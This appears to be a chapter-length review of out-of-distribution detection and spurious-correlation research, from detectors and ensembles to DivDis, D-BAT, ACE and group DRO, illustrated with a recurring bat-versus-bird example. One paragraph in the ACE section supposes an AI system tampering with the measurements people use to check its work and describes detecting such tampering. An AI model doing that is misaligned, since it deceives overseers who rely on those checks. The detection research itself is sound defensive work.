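*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats its title question mathematically. It defines detection as learnable if there is a method whose error approaches the lowest that any rule in its set can achieve as the number of training examples grows. The same method must do this for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions that the developer considers possible, and it trains only on examples from the familiar one.

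If the developer doesn't rule out any pair of distributions, detection is not learnable, except in the trivial case where all the available rules accept the same inputs. The foreign distribution could overlap with the familiar one in any way, and the training examples contain no information about where. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and concluded that researchers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

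Detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, even for detectors that may use any rule and as many training examples as they need. Suppose that inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that the only foreign input is one particular number that never occurs in training. Any finite training set also lacks most of the familiar numbers. A detector that refuses every number it hasn't seen would therefore refuse most familiar inputs, and one that accepts unseen numbers would accept the foreign number too. The result disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable under certain conditions if a perfect rule exists and the set of rules is simple enough for ordinary learning.

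Detection becomes possible if familiar and foreign inputs are always more than some known distance τ apart. Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues had already shown that a nearest-neighbour detector works under this assumption if the inputs lie in a bounded region and the classifier can learn the familiar labels.

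The two-feature bat meets the condition. It is 1.9 units from the line that contains all the birds and mammals, however faint they are, so a developer could set τ to 1.8. With a sparrow at (3, 1) in the training set, the method accepts the faint bird, which is 1.6 units away, and refuses the bat, which is 2 units away. The logit has no such gap, because a slightly faint bird can have the same value as the bat.

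With photographs, a developer rarely knows whether the gap exists or how large it is. The training set also has to be dense enough for most familiar inputs to fall within τ of an example, which can take an enormous number of pictures when each has thousands of features. The theorem explains why detection can work well when foreign inputs look very different from familiar ones, but a developer can't use it to predict whether the next foreign input will look that different.

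### What the tests reward

Researchers usually test a detector by training a classifier on one image dataset and treating another dataset as outside the training distribution. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that this often rewards detectors for picking up differences in how the datasets were collected and processed, rather than for recognising new kinds of object. They found that very simple methods did reasonably well on the standard tests. One dataset treated as outside the CIFAR-10 distribution contained dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes.

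Ahmed and Courville recommend splitting a single collection instead. With ten classes, a researcher trains ten classifiers, each with a different class left out, and tests whether a detector notices the missing class. They also propose harder tests with closely related classes, such as six kinds of spider. One of their hypothetical examples closely resembles the bat example. If only one animal in the training data has fur, a classifier can recognise it by its fur and ignore its shape. The classifier would then do well on an ordinary test but fail to notice that a furry animal with a different shape is new.

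*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) is a larger test that keeps the style of the pictures as constant as possible. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all taken from the larger collection that supplied ImageNet's thousand classes. It excludes classes that overlap with the training labels or that people could not tell apart from them. It also excludes all living things, because the category system was inconsistent for them, so the test can't show how well a detector would handle a bat.

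Yang and colleagues then compared new kinds of object in this test with familiar kinds in paintings, cartoons and other artistic styles, using a separate network to match groups of pictures equally far from ImageNet. Recent detectors were better at catching familiar objects in an unusual style than new objects in an ordinary style. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich also made two detectors rank it as far stranger than the original, although the classifier's confidence fell only from 1.00 to 0.98.

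In experiments with nine detectors and 13 network designs, the newer detectors were hardly better than plain confidence at finding new classes and no better at finding the classifier's mistakes. Finding mistakes may matter more to a user. A test that counts every bat as a new class gives a detector credit for rejecting bats the classifier mislabels "bird", but also for rejecting bats it correctly labels "mammal", which the user would want to keep.

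### Where detectors succeed

Detectors are still useful when foreign inputs look very different from the training data. Li and colleagues found that methods combining features with logits did well on surface textures. Some of this success may come from recognising an unusual style rather than a new kind of object. That would be a problem for a biologist looking for new species, but not for an operator who wants to know whether a camera is broken.

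Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, tried to improve detection of the harder pictures. They argue that simplicity bias leads a network to judge a picture by its most easily recognised part. In their example, an ordinary network looks only at the dog in a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea, and gives its answer with 53% confidence. Their method reduces this to 21% in four steps:

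1. It divides the network's features into six groups, called slots, which ideally correspond to different objects or parts of objects. During training, the slots must contain enough information to reconstruct the original features.
2. It classifies each slot separately and adds up the scores to label the whole picture.
3. It records which combinations of slot labels occur in the training pictures.
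4. It gives a new picture one of three scores, depending on whether the slots all agree, form a combination known from training, or form a new combination.

Dai and colleagues compared this detector with nine others on five foreign collections. They used two networks, one trained on labelled pictures and the other, DINOv2, on unlabelled ones. The table also gives separate results for the hardest collection, whose classes are very similar to those in ImageNet. "Best other" is the best result among the nine other detectors in each column.

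| Network and detector | FPR95, average | AUROC, average | FPR95, hardest | AUROC, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures, co-occurrence | 47% | 0.86 | 77% | 0.73 |
| Labelled pictures, best other | 49% | 0.84 | 84% | 0.72 |
| DINOv2, co-occurrence | 39% | 0.88 | 78% | 0.72 |
| DINOv2, best other | 41% | 0.87 | 79% | 0.76 |

The average gains are small but consistent. On the hardest dataset, the method still accepts more than three quarters of the out-of-distribution images, and with DINOv2, another detector has a higher AUROC.

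Most of the improvement comes from requiring the slots to reconstruct the features, which lowered the FPR95 from 36.0% to 30.7% in a test on 200 ImageNet classes. Scoring pictures by their combination of labels lowered it further, to 28.2%.

These results don't answer Li and colleagues' main objection. The slots reconstruct features that the underlying network has already computed, so they can't recover a difference between cats and dogs that the network never learned. Each slot also gets one of the familiar labels, so the method can detect an unusual mixture of labels but not a new object whose parts all resemble the same familiar object.

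A further weakness is that the method scores a new combination using only the confidence of the most confident slot. Suppose one slot is labeled "bird" with 99% confidence because of a bat's wings, and another is labeled "mammal" with 99% confidence because of its fur. The bat scores 0.99 even if that combination never occurred in training. When all the slots agree, the score is the highest slot confidence multiplied by the confidence for the whole picture. A sparrow whose slots are all labeled "bird" with 99% confidence therefore scores at most 0.99, and no threshold could accept the sparrow and reject the bat. The method works only if slots tend to become less confident when a picture is unfamiliar, which they did often enough in the tests to produce the modest gains.

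Using unusual combinations as a warning can also conflict with the classifier's purpose. Ahmed and Courville argue that a bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a room classifier, but that an object classifier should still recognise the bed.

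## Using several models and asking where they disagree

A detector that relies on one classifier's features or scores tends to miss differences that the classifier never learned to detect. A developer can also train several classifiers on the same data and compare their answers. They should agree about sparrows and cows, because the training data determine those labels. If some label the bat a bird and others label it a mammal, the developer can infer that the data don't determine its label. This works only if the classifiers label the bat differently, and classifiers trained in the usual way often don't.

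### Ensembles and their shared bias

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, usually by averaging their probabilities. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the best-known version for neural networks. Several networks of the same design are trained on the same data, each from different random starting weights. The original method also trains them on slightly altered inputs, which makes the probabilities change more smoothly from one input to the next.

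According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), many researchers regard deep ensembles as the best method in practice for estimating a network's uncertainty. Their main drawback is the extra computation, since every input has to pass through every member of the ensemble. Both the average and the spread of the members' answers are useful. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), for instance, measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the members' probabilities.

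The two-feature classifier shows how an ensemble can fail. Training never changes the component of a member's starting weights in the direction (1, −3), which affects the bat's logit but not a sparrow's or a cow's. If each starting weight is random with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after about 1,000 steps the bat's logit averages 5.5 across members, with a standard deviation of 0.19. Nearly every member therefore gives "bird" a probability between 99.4% and 99.7%. A member would have to be 29 standard deviations from the average to label the bat a mammal.

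The members agree because they share a bias towards the larger feature, and small random starts hardly change its effect. In this idealised case they agree exactly about sparrows, so even a tiny spread in their outputs for the bat would distinguish it from a sparrow. Real members also vary a little on familiar inputs. If one member trained for 20% longer than another, their logits for a sparrow would differ by about 0.18, which is as much as members typically vary on the bat.

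In real networks, disagreement gives some information about unfamiliar inputs. D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50 disagreed about twice as often on objects in unusual settings as on ordinary photographs. But an ensemble can fail badly when a shortcut feature predicts the training labels perfectly. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained classifiers on pictures in which every land bird had land behind it and every waterbird had water, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. On the worst combination, a two-member ensemble labelled 34.8% of the pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing. Choosing the better member using some labelled test pictures raised this only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to rely on the bird.

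### Keeping the uncertainty that the data did not remove

A Bayesian classifier uses a probability distribution over sets of weights instead of a single set. The developer chooses the initial distribution, called the prior, before training. Training then lowers the probability of weights that fit the training data badly. To classify an input, the classifier averages the predictions from all possible sets of weights, in proportion to each set's probability.

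In the two-feature example, the training animals provide no evidence about the weights in the direction (1, −3), so the classifier keeps all of its prior uncertainty there. If the logit has mean μ and standard deviation s, the averaged probability is approximately

p(bird) ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Moving the weights one unit in the direction (1, −3) changes the bat's logit by 1.9, so s is 1.9 times the prior's spread. The table keeps the mean weights fixed at their values after 1,000 steps and leaves out any small uncertainty remaining along (3, 1). It includes the faint bird, which is the real bird in fog with features half as strong as a sparrow's.

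| Prior spread | Bat | Faint bird | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 97.2% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 96.9% | 99.9% |

With a spread of 3, a 90% threshold rejects the bat and accepts the faint bird. Unlike a detector based only on the logit, the Bayesian classifier also uses the direction of the features, and of the three animals, only the bat has a component in the untested direction.

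The result depends on the prior's spread, which the data can't determine. With a spread of 1, the classifier confidently labels the bat a bird, while with a spread of 10 its prediction is close to a guess. The prior's shape matters too. If the prior gives the coat weight three times the spread of the flight weight, the average logit for the bat becomes zero and its probability 50%, as if the developer had rescaled the two features to the same size. With equal spreads, the classifier still labels the bat a bird however wide the prior is.

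An ensemble would give nearly the same answers as the Bayesian classifier if its starting weights had the same spread as the prior, because training doesn't change the weights in the untested direction. With a spread of 3, about one member in six would label the bat a mammal. Small starting weights therefore act like a narrow prior, although the developer may not have meant to encode any belief about bats.

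*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) applies this idea to the networks whose confidence approaches 100% far from the training data. As an input moves away from the data, its logit and the uncertainty about that logit both grow in proportion to the distance, so the ratio in the formula approaches a constant. With a prior spread of 3, multiplying the bat's features by any number, however large, never raises the predicted probability that it is a bird above 82.5%.

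Kristiadi and colleagues proved this for networks with two labels, and showed that it is enough to treat the last layer's weights as uncertain. If w is the vector of average last-layer weights and λ is their smallest variance in any direction, confidence far from the data is at most

σ(|w| / √(πλ/8)).

This limit is always below 100%, but it can be very close to 100% if the variance in some direction is small.

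Their method, a Laplace approximation, works on an already trained network. It centres a bell-shaped distribution on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss. For two-label networks, the formula above leaves every predicted label unchanged. Applying the method only to the last layer increased the time to classify the CIFAR-10 test pictures from 1.2 to 1.7 seconds, while two versions that covered all layers took 100 seconds or more.

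The table shows the results for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with the Bayesian treatment applied only to its last layer:

| Pictures | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, Bayesian | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 97.1% | 92.8% | | |
| House numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| Scenes | 74.5% | 57.4% | 0.919 | 0.927 |
| Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 0.109 | 1.000 |

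In this case, the method almost completely solved the problem for extreme noise. It also lowered confidence on both unfamiliar and familiar photographs, so it hardly helped to tell them apart. It did not always work well on extreme noise. On a network trained on handwritten digits, the last-layer version still had an average confidence of 99.9%, while the best all-layer version reduced it to 55.6%.

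Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the prior by balancing high confidence on held-out familiar images against low confidence on random noise, so the prior depends partly on a sample of unfamiliar inputs, much as training does in outlier exposure. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort method" whose reliability is only empirical, and combines it with training that lowers confidence on a set of unlabelled OOD inputs.

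A last-layer method also can't help if the network never learned to detect fur, because the bat and the sparrow then get the same probability under any prior.

### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains several models to fit the labelled training pictures but give different answers on a second, unlabelled set. This second set must come from the source where the classifier will be used.

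DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Training minimises

Σ loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(share of each label given by fᵢ, expected share).

The first term is each head's cross-entropy loss on the labelled pictures. MI is mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled pictures reveal about another's. It is zero when the answers are statistically independent. KL measures the difference between two distributions, and the last term uses it to discourage a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

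The full method has four steps:

1. Train all heads together with this objective, using a batch of labelled and a batch of unlabelled pictures at each step.
2. Rank the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' predictions differ.
3. Ask a person to label the few pictures at the top of the list.
4. Keep the head that gets the most of these labels right.

Lee and colleagues penalise dependence between heads instead of rewarding disagreement directly. If one head gave the opposite of another's answer on every unlabelled picture, the two would disagree completely but could still use the same feature.

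Suppose the unlabelled set contains sparrows, cows, bats and penguins in equal numbers. If one head learns to use flight and the other the coat, they agree on the sparrows and cows but give opposite labels to the bats and penguins. Knowing one head's answer then doesn't help predict the other's, so their mutual information is zero. The pictures at the top of the list are bats and penguins, and a person who labels one bat "mammal" rules out the flight rule. This label doesn't prove that the coat rule is right, because the rule "bird if it flies and has feathers" also labels the bat a mammal. A labelled penguin would distinguish these two rules.

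In the test with land birds and waterbirds, DivDis with two models labelled 82.4% of the pictures correctly for the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. With four labelled pictures from the test source, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128. On Shah and colleagues' pictures that join a digit to a car or truck, DivDis labelled more than 75% correctly, while ordinary training did no better than guessing.

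The method also worked on a large medical dataset that had no artificial shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained it to detect tumours in tissue images, using about 456,000 labelled images and 600,000 unlabelled ones. It correctly classified 90.4% of images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled images.

The advantage is less clear when some training examples already break the shortcut. On a set of celebrity photographs, a competing method reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group and DivDis only 55.0% when developers could tune each method with labels for every group. When they could tune only for average accuracy, the competing method fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis therefore looks most useful when the developer has no labelled counterexamples, as with the bat.

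Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method at about the same time. Their method, D-BAT (its name is unrelated to the animal), trains separate models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second minimises its usual loss plus α times a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabelled picture:

−ln(p₁(bird) · p₂(mammal) + p₁(mammal) · p₂(bird))

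The expression in brackets is the probability that two labels differ when one is sampled from each model's predicted probabilities. Suppose the first model is 99.6% confident that the bat is a bird. The penalty is 4.8 if the second model is equally confident in "bird", and 0.008 if it is equally confident in "mammal".

Pagliardini and colleagues proved that this works in a case almost identical to the two-feature bat. In their case, two yes/no features predict the label perfectly in training, and the first model uses only one of them. If the unlabelled examples cover the missing combinations evenly, the second model learns to use only the other feature. For the bat classifier, an even mixture of bats and penguins would cover those combinations.

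The table gives a single model's accuracy on test pictures where the shortcut no longer works or, for the tumour images, on pictures from a new hospital. In the last column, the unlabelled pictures come from a different source than the test pictures.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | D-BAT, same source | D-BAT, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a piece of clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
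| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumour images | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The last column matters most for inputs that nobody expected. For the digits joined to cars and trucks, the different source contained other objects, such as frogs and cats. Training models to disagree on those images made the model only slightly better at telling cars from trucks. On a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday objects, which had no built-in shortcut, D-BAT barely changed a single model's accuracy.

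A developer can also keep both models and average their predictions. If one classifies by flight and the other by coat, with equal confidence, their average for the bat is 50%, while the faint bird stays at 96.9%. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this effect on real photographs by training four-member ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes and then showing them images from CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensembles' confidence was often above 90%, while the D-BAT ensembles' was mostly below 70%. On familiar pictures, the D-BAT ensembles were 91.2% accurate, compared with 92% for the ordinary ones. D-BAT used the other five CIFAR-10 classes as its unlabelled pictures, an advantage the ordinary ensembles lacked.

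### Asking which rule the person meant

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, had a similar idea. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* starts with the legend of the tank detector. A person who saw the labelled photographs might notice that the labels could mean tanks, sunny weather or bright pictures, and ask which was intended. The page calls this an ambiguous induction and discusses how a learning system could notice it.

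One standard way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask a person about only the inputs nearest the classifier's boundary. Arbital explains why this may not help. A system that had learned brightness instead of tanks might generate meaningless images of medium brightness and ask about those. The user would answer that none of them shows a tank, and the system would conclude that only very bright pictures count, which makes its boundary more exact but for the wrong concept. The two-feature classifier has the same problem. It classifies the bat with 99.6% confidence, far from the boundary, so a developer who labelled only the animals with the least certain classifications would probably not label the bat.

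Arbital suggests looking for a second rule that also explains the labels. One way would be to block the concept the system has already learned, train it again and see whether it learns something substantially different. D-BAT does something similar by penalising the second model for repeating the first one's answers. *GEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating how well systems generate hypotheses, offers a way to measure how much the resulting rules differ. It treats two hypotheses that fit the observations as distinct if they make different predictions for some unseen input, and counts how many different predictions a set of hypotheses makes per input.

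Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, developed the idea under the name concept extrapolation. The task is to start with a concept that a person has labelled in one setting and find the classifier that matches it in another, using only unlabelled examples from the second setting. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman demonstrated the idea by recreating the tank legend. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and trained an image classifier to separate them. It correctly classified all the training pictures they displayed, but it no longer separated the two groups clearly on similar pictures where tanks and brightness were less strongly linked.

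Their algorithm then produced a second classifier that also fit the original labels. To show how the classifiers differed, Leask and colleagues selected the two pictures with the most disagreement. The first classifier labelled one picture a tank, while the second labelled it a forest. The labels were reversed for the other picture. A person could tell from these pictures that the first classifier used brightness and the second detected tanks. The demonstration shows that disagreement can be used to explain a classifier's rule as well as correct it, but it includes no accuracy figures or description of the algorithm.

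### How often the rules should disagree

The published methods encourage different amounts of disagreement. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that each method's accuracy therefore depends on the mixture of unlabelled pictures. D-BAT works best if the right and wrong rules disagree on every unlabelled picture, as the flight and coat rules would on a set of only bats and penguins, whereas DivDis works best if they disagree on half, as they would on equal numbers of all four animals. On the pictures of digits joined to cars and trucks, using a mixture other than a method's best one reduced accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

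A developer who doesn't yet know the right rule can't easily check which mixture the unlabelled set contains. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this weakness in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Their method, ACE, is a full version of concept extrapolation, and Aligned AI partly funded the work. The developer specifies only a minimum share of unlabelled pictures on which the rules should disagree. At each training step, ACE finds the pictures on which its two heads already come closest to disagreeing and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those pictures. The required share starts at zero and rises gradually to the developer's figure.

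Daniels and colleagues tested the methods with shares from 10% to 100%. ACE was the most accurate when the developer's estimate was at or just below the true share. A version that assumed 50% did badly when the true share was lower, and a version that assumed 10% lost accuracy as the true share rose. ACE works on a wider range of mixtures than the earlier methods, but the developer still has to make a reasonable guess at the share.

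They also tested a version of the land bird and waterbird pictures in which a few training pictures broke the link between bird and background:

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy, worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| ACE, assuming 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% |
| ACE, assuming 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% |

The difference between the best version of ACE and DivDis is small compared with the variation between training runs. D-BAT's average accuracy varied widely from run to run, and Pagliardini and colleagues had found that it raised accuracy on this collection from 86.0% to 88.7%. D-BAT's low average here may therefore depend on how Daniels and colleagues set up and selected the models.

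Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the share by increasing it until the loss on held-back pictures rises sharply. This method worked well on artificial datasets and moderately well on more realistic ones. They admit choosing the cut-off for a "sharp" rise using information about the right answers, which a developer wouldn't have.

None of these experiments had a share below 10%. If a wildlife camera records one bat for every hundred animals, even the cautious version of ACE would have to make its models disagree about many animals that the flight and coat rules classify the same way. A developer could specify 1% instead, but the experiments don't show whether ACE would then find the bats.

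ACE has also been useful for detecting measurement tampering, a problem closer to Armstrong's original concern. An AI system might tamper with the measurements people use to check its work, so a detector has to distinguish good results from faked ones. Daniels and colleagues trained ACE on trusted measurements and unlabelled examples that included tampering. On one of two datasets, its AUROC was within 0.01 of the best method's, even though that method also used the untrusted measurements. On the other dataset, ACE clearly beat the simpler methods but not the best one.

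### Too many possible rules

Two rules are enough to represent the choice between flight and coat, but a neural network can express far more rules than that. For 100 unlabelled pictures and two labels, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, about 10³⁰. A flexible enough network could produce any of them and still fit the training data. Benoit and colleagues proved that disagreement alone doesn't narrow down these sets enough. For 100 pictures, there can be 199 rules such that any two disagree on at least half of the pictures, yet none is right on more than half.

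DivDis and D-BAT often succeed with only two models because inductive bias makes networks more likely to learn some rules than others. Once the penalty excludes the first rule, this bias determines which rule the second model learns. If it favours a rule about the camera over one about fur, the second model may be no better than the first. For example, Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if the unlabelled pictures look different from the training pictures, the second model can learn to recognise the difference and reverse its answers only on the unlabelled pictures, without learning a new feature of the animals.

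Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, both on the birds with misleading backgrounds and on the everyday objects. No network was best on both. Adding more models did not make up for a worse network. With the second-best network on the bird pictures, DivDis correctly classified 49.4% of the worst combination of bird and background with two models and 48.4% with five, while D-BAT scored 57.1% with either number.

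The best choice of network also depended on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for the same training pictures and ran D-BAT on each with two network designs. On one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and ResNet-18 only 56.7%. On the other, ResNet-18 reached 77.0% and the simple network 55.4%. They constructed the sets to produce this reversal, so the experiment shows that such reversals can occur but not how common they are.

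*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a way to train disagreeing models without a separate set of unlabelled pictures. This removes a practical obstacle, but the developer loses evidence about which missing combinations actually occur. Without pictures of bats or penguins, the method would have to use other animals to separate flight from coat.

Recent theory supports the view that some outside information is necessary. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) shows for one class of models that predictions about unseen cases need assumptions that connect them to observed ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that if a misleading feature behaves the same way in every source of training data, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. If its behaviour varies enough, a few very different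 sources can be more informative than many similar ones. Adding a few penguins would therefore help more than adding sparrows and cows from a second farm.

### Who chooses

When two models disagree, choosing between them requires outside information. Almost anyone can label the bat, and Lee and colleagues found that a single label was sometimes enough to choose between two heads. They also suggest showing a person which part of a familiar picture each head uses. On the joined pictures, one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle, so a person who knew that the vehicle mattered could choose without any new labels.

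Choosing a model is harder if the person can't recognise the right answer, as with an unfamiliar disease in a scan, or if none of the models has learned the correct rule. Benoit and colleagues assumed in their tests that someone would always pick the best available model, so the errors they measured came from the models, and a careful person with perfect labels could not have avoided them.

A commenter on the Arbital page argued that a fairly sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about an ambiguous picture, and that the difficulty is getting it to act on that prediction rather than improving its ability to learn. Another replied that this assumes the system has already learned what a user is and what the user wants, and that these concepts, if learned from examples, could be ambiguous in the same way as the tank. The first commenter suggested using easier concepts to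 help learn harder ones, and the discussion ended with agreement that this would require care about how far to trust the earliest concepts.

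## Changing the features a classifier relies on

A developer who has labelled one bat can use it to choose between finished models, or add it to the training data and retrain the classifier.

### One labelled bat

As before, the widest-margin rule has the shortest weights that score every training animal at least 1 on its correct side. With the bat at (3, −1) in the training data, this puts two conditions on the flight weight w₁ and the coat weight w₂:

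3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for the other animals, and −3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for the bat.

Adding the two conditions gives w₂ ≥ 1, and the weights (0, 1) satisfy both. The widest-margin rule therefore gives flight no weight and classifies by coat alone. It labels the penguin a bird, although the training data still contain no penguins.

Gradient descent tends towards this rule, but it can take a very long time to get close. Suppose one training animal in 1,000 is a bat, and the step size is 0.1 as before:

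| Steps of training, about | Probability of "bird" for a sparrow | Probability of "bird" for the bat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 20,000 | 99.95% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 6% |

For more than 1,000 steps, the classifier grows more confident that the bat is a bird, even though its training data include a correctly labelled bat. The other 999 animals each pull the weights in the direction (3, 1), and the bat pulls them in the direction (−3, 1). At first all the pulls are equally strong, so the bat has almost no influence. It begins to matter only when the classifier is about 99.9% confident about the other animals, because their pulls are then very weak. With one bat in 10,000 animals, the classifier would need about 250,000 steps to label it correctly.

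Developers can avoid this wait by making rare examples count more in the loss. If the bat counts as much as all the other animals together, the gradients for the flight weight cancel at the first step, and that weight stays at zero. After 1,000 steps, the classifier is 99% confident both that a sparrow is a bird and that the bat is a mammal.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved a general version of the slow correction. They studied data in which one feature always matches the label and a shortcut matches it for a share p of the examples. Even if the widest-margin rule ignores the shortcut, its influence after t steps, relative to that of the reliable feature, shrinks only about as fast as

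ln(p / (1 − p)) / ln t.

For p = 0.999 the numerator is 6.9, and ln t is only 13.8 after a million steps. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested neural networks on pictures where a shortcut gave the right label half of the time. They then copied the pictures where it was right until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the shortcut, although the copying added no new pictures.

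In real data, the widest-margin rule may itself use the shortcut. Suppose the coat is hard to see on some ordinary birds and mammals, where its value is only 0.2 or −0.2, but is clearly visible on the one bat in training. The widest-margin weights are then about (0.22, 1.67). This rule labels the training bat correctly but mislabels a new bat with hard-to-see fur, at (3, −0.2), as a bird. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this situation is common because a large group of examples usually includes more difficult ones than a small group does.

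Giving the bat extra weight doesn't solve this second problem, because the widest-margin rule depends only on where the examples lie. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) found that for linear classifiers on separable data, such weights change how fast training approaches the rule. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar pattern in networks that tell cats from dogs. Counting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other changed the networks' answers early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Penalising large weights within the network restored some of the effect.

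### Waterbirds and the worst group

Most research on rare combinations of features uses a test called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for generating pictures of rare groups, lists the 4,795 training pictures as follows:

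| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that looked only at the background would get 95% of these pictures right, but it would get every waterbird on land wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which *HSFM* (2026) writes as

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of the accuracy on g.

For Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

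### Training for the worst group

Instead of the average loss over all pictures, group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss on group g).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Sagawa and colleagues train the network in four repeated steps, starting with equal weights for all groups:

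1. Take a training picture and calculate its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant.
3. Rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Change the parameters to lower the loss on the picture, with a step proportional to its group's weight.

A group with high losses gains weight until the network improves on it. The table compares this with ordinary training and with a simpler method that draws training pictures equally often from each group:

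| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Groups drawn equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

These results depend on preventing the network from fitting the training pictures perfectly. With standard settings, both ordinary training and group DRO labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The worst group's training loss was then almost zero, which left group DRO little to improve. Its worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 76.9%. Making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual raised this to 84.6%, and an allowance that made the method fit small groups more closely raised it to 90.5%.

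Under ordinary training, the same strong penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every picture, and training kept its average accuracy high by fitting the common pictures at the expense of the rare ones. The penalty therefore helps only when combined with a method that protects the rare groups.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, give a theoretical reason for the difficulty. They show that when a network is large enough, many methods that reweight examples during training end up close to the result of ordinary training, and that adding a small penalty doesn't change this. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that a large network can memorise the rare pictures while relying mainly on the shortcut. *Mitigating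 Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) extends group DRO to cases where the rare group looks different at test time. This change lowers the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods on Waterbirds.

### Finding the rare pictures without group labels

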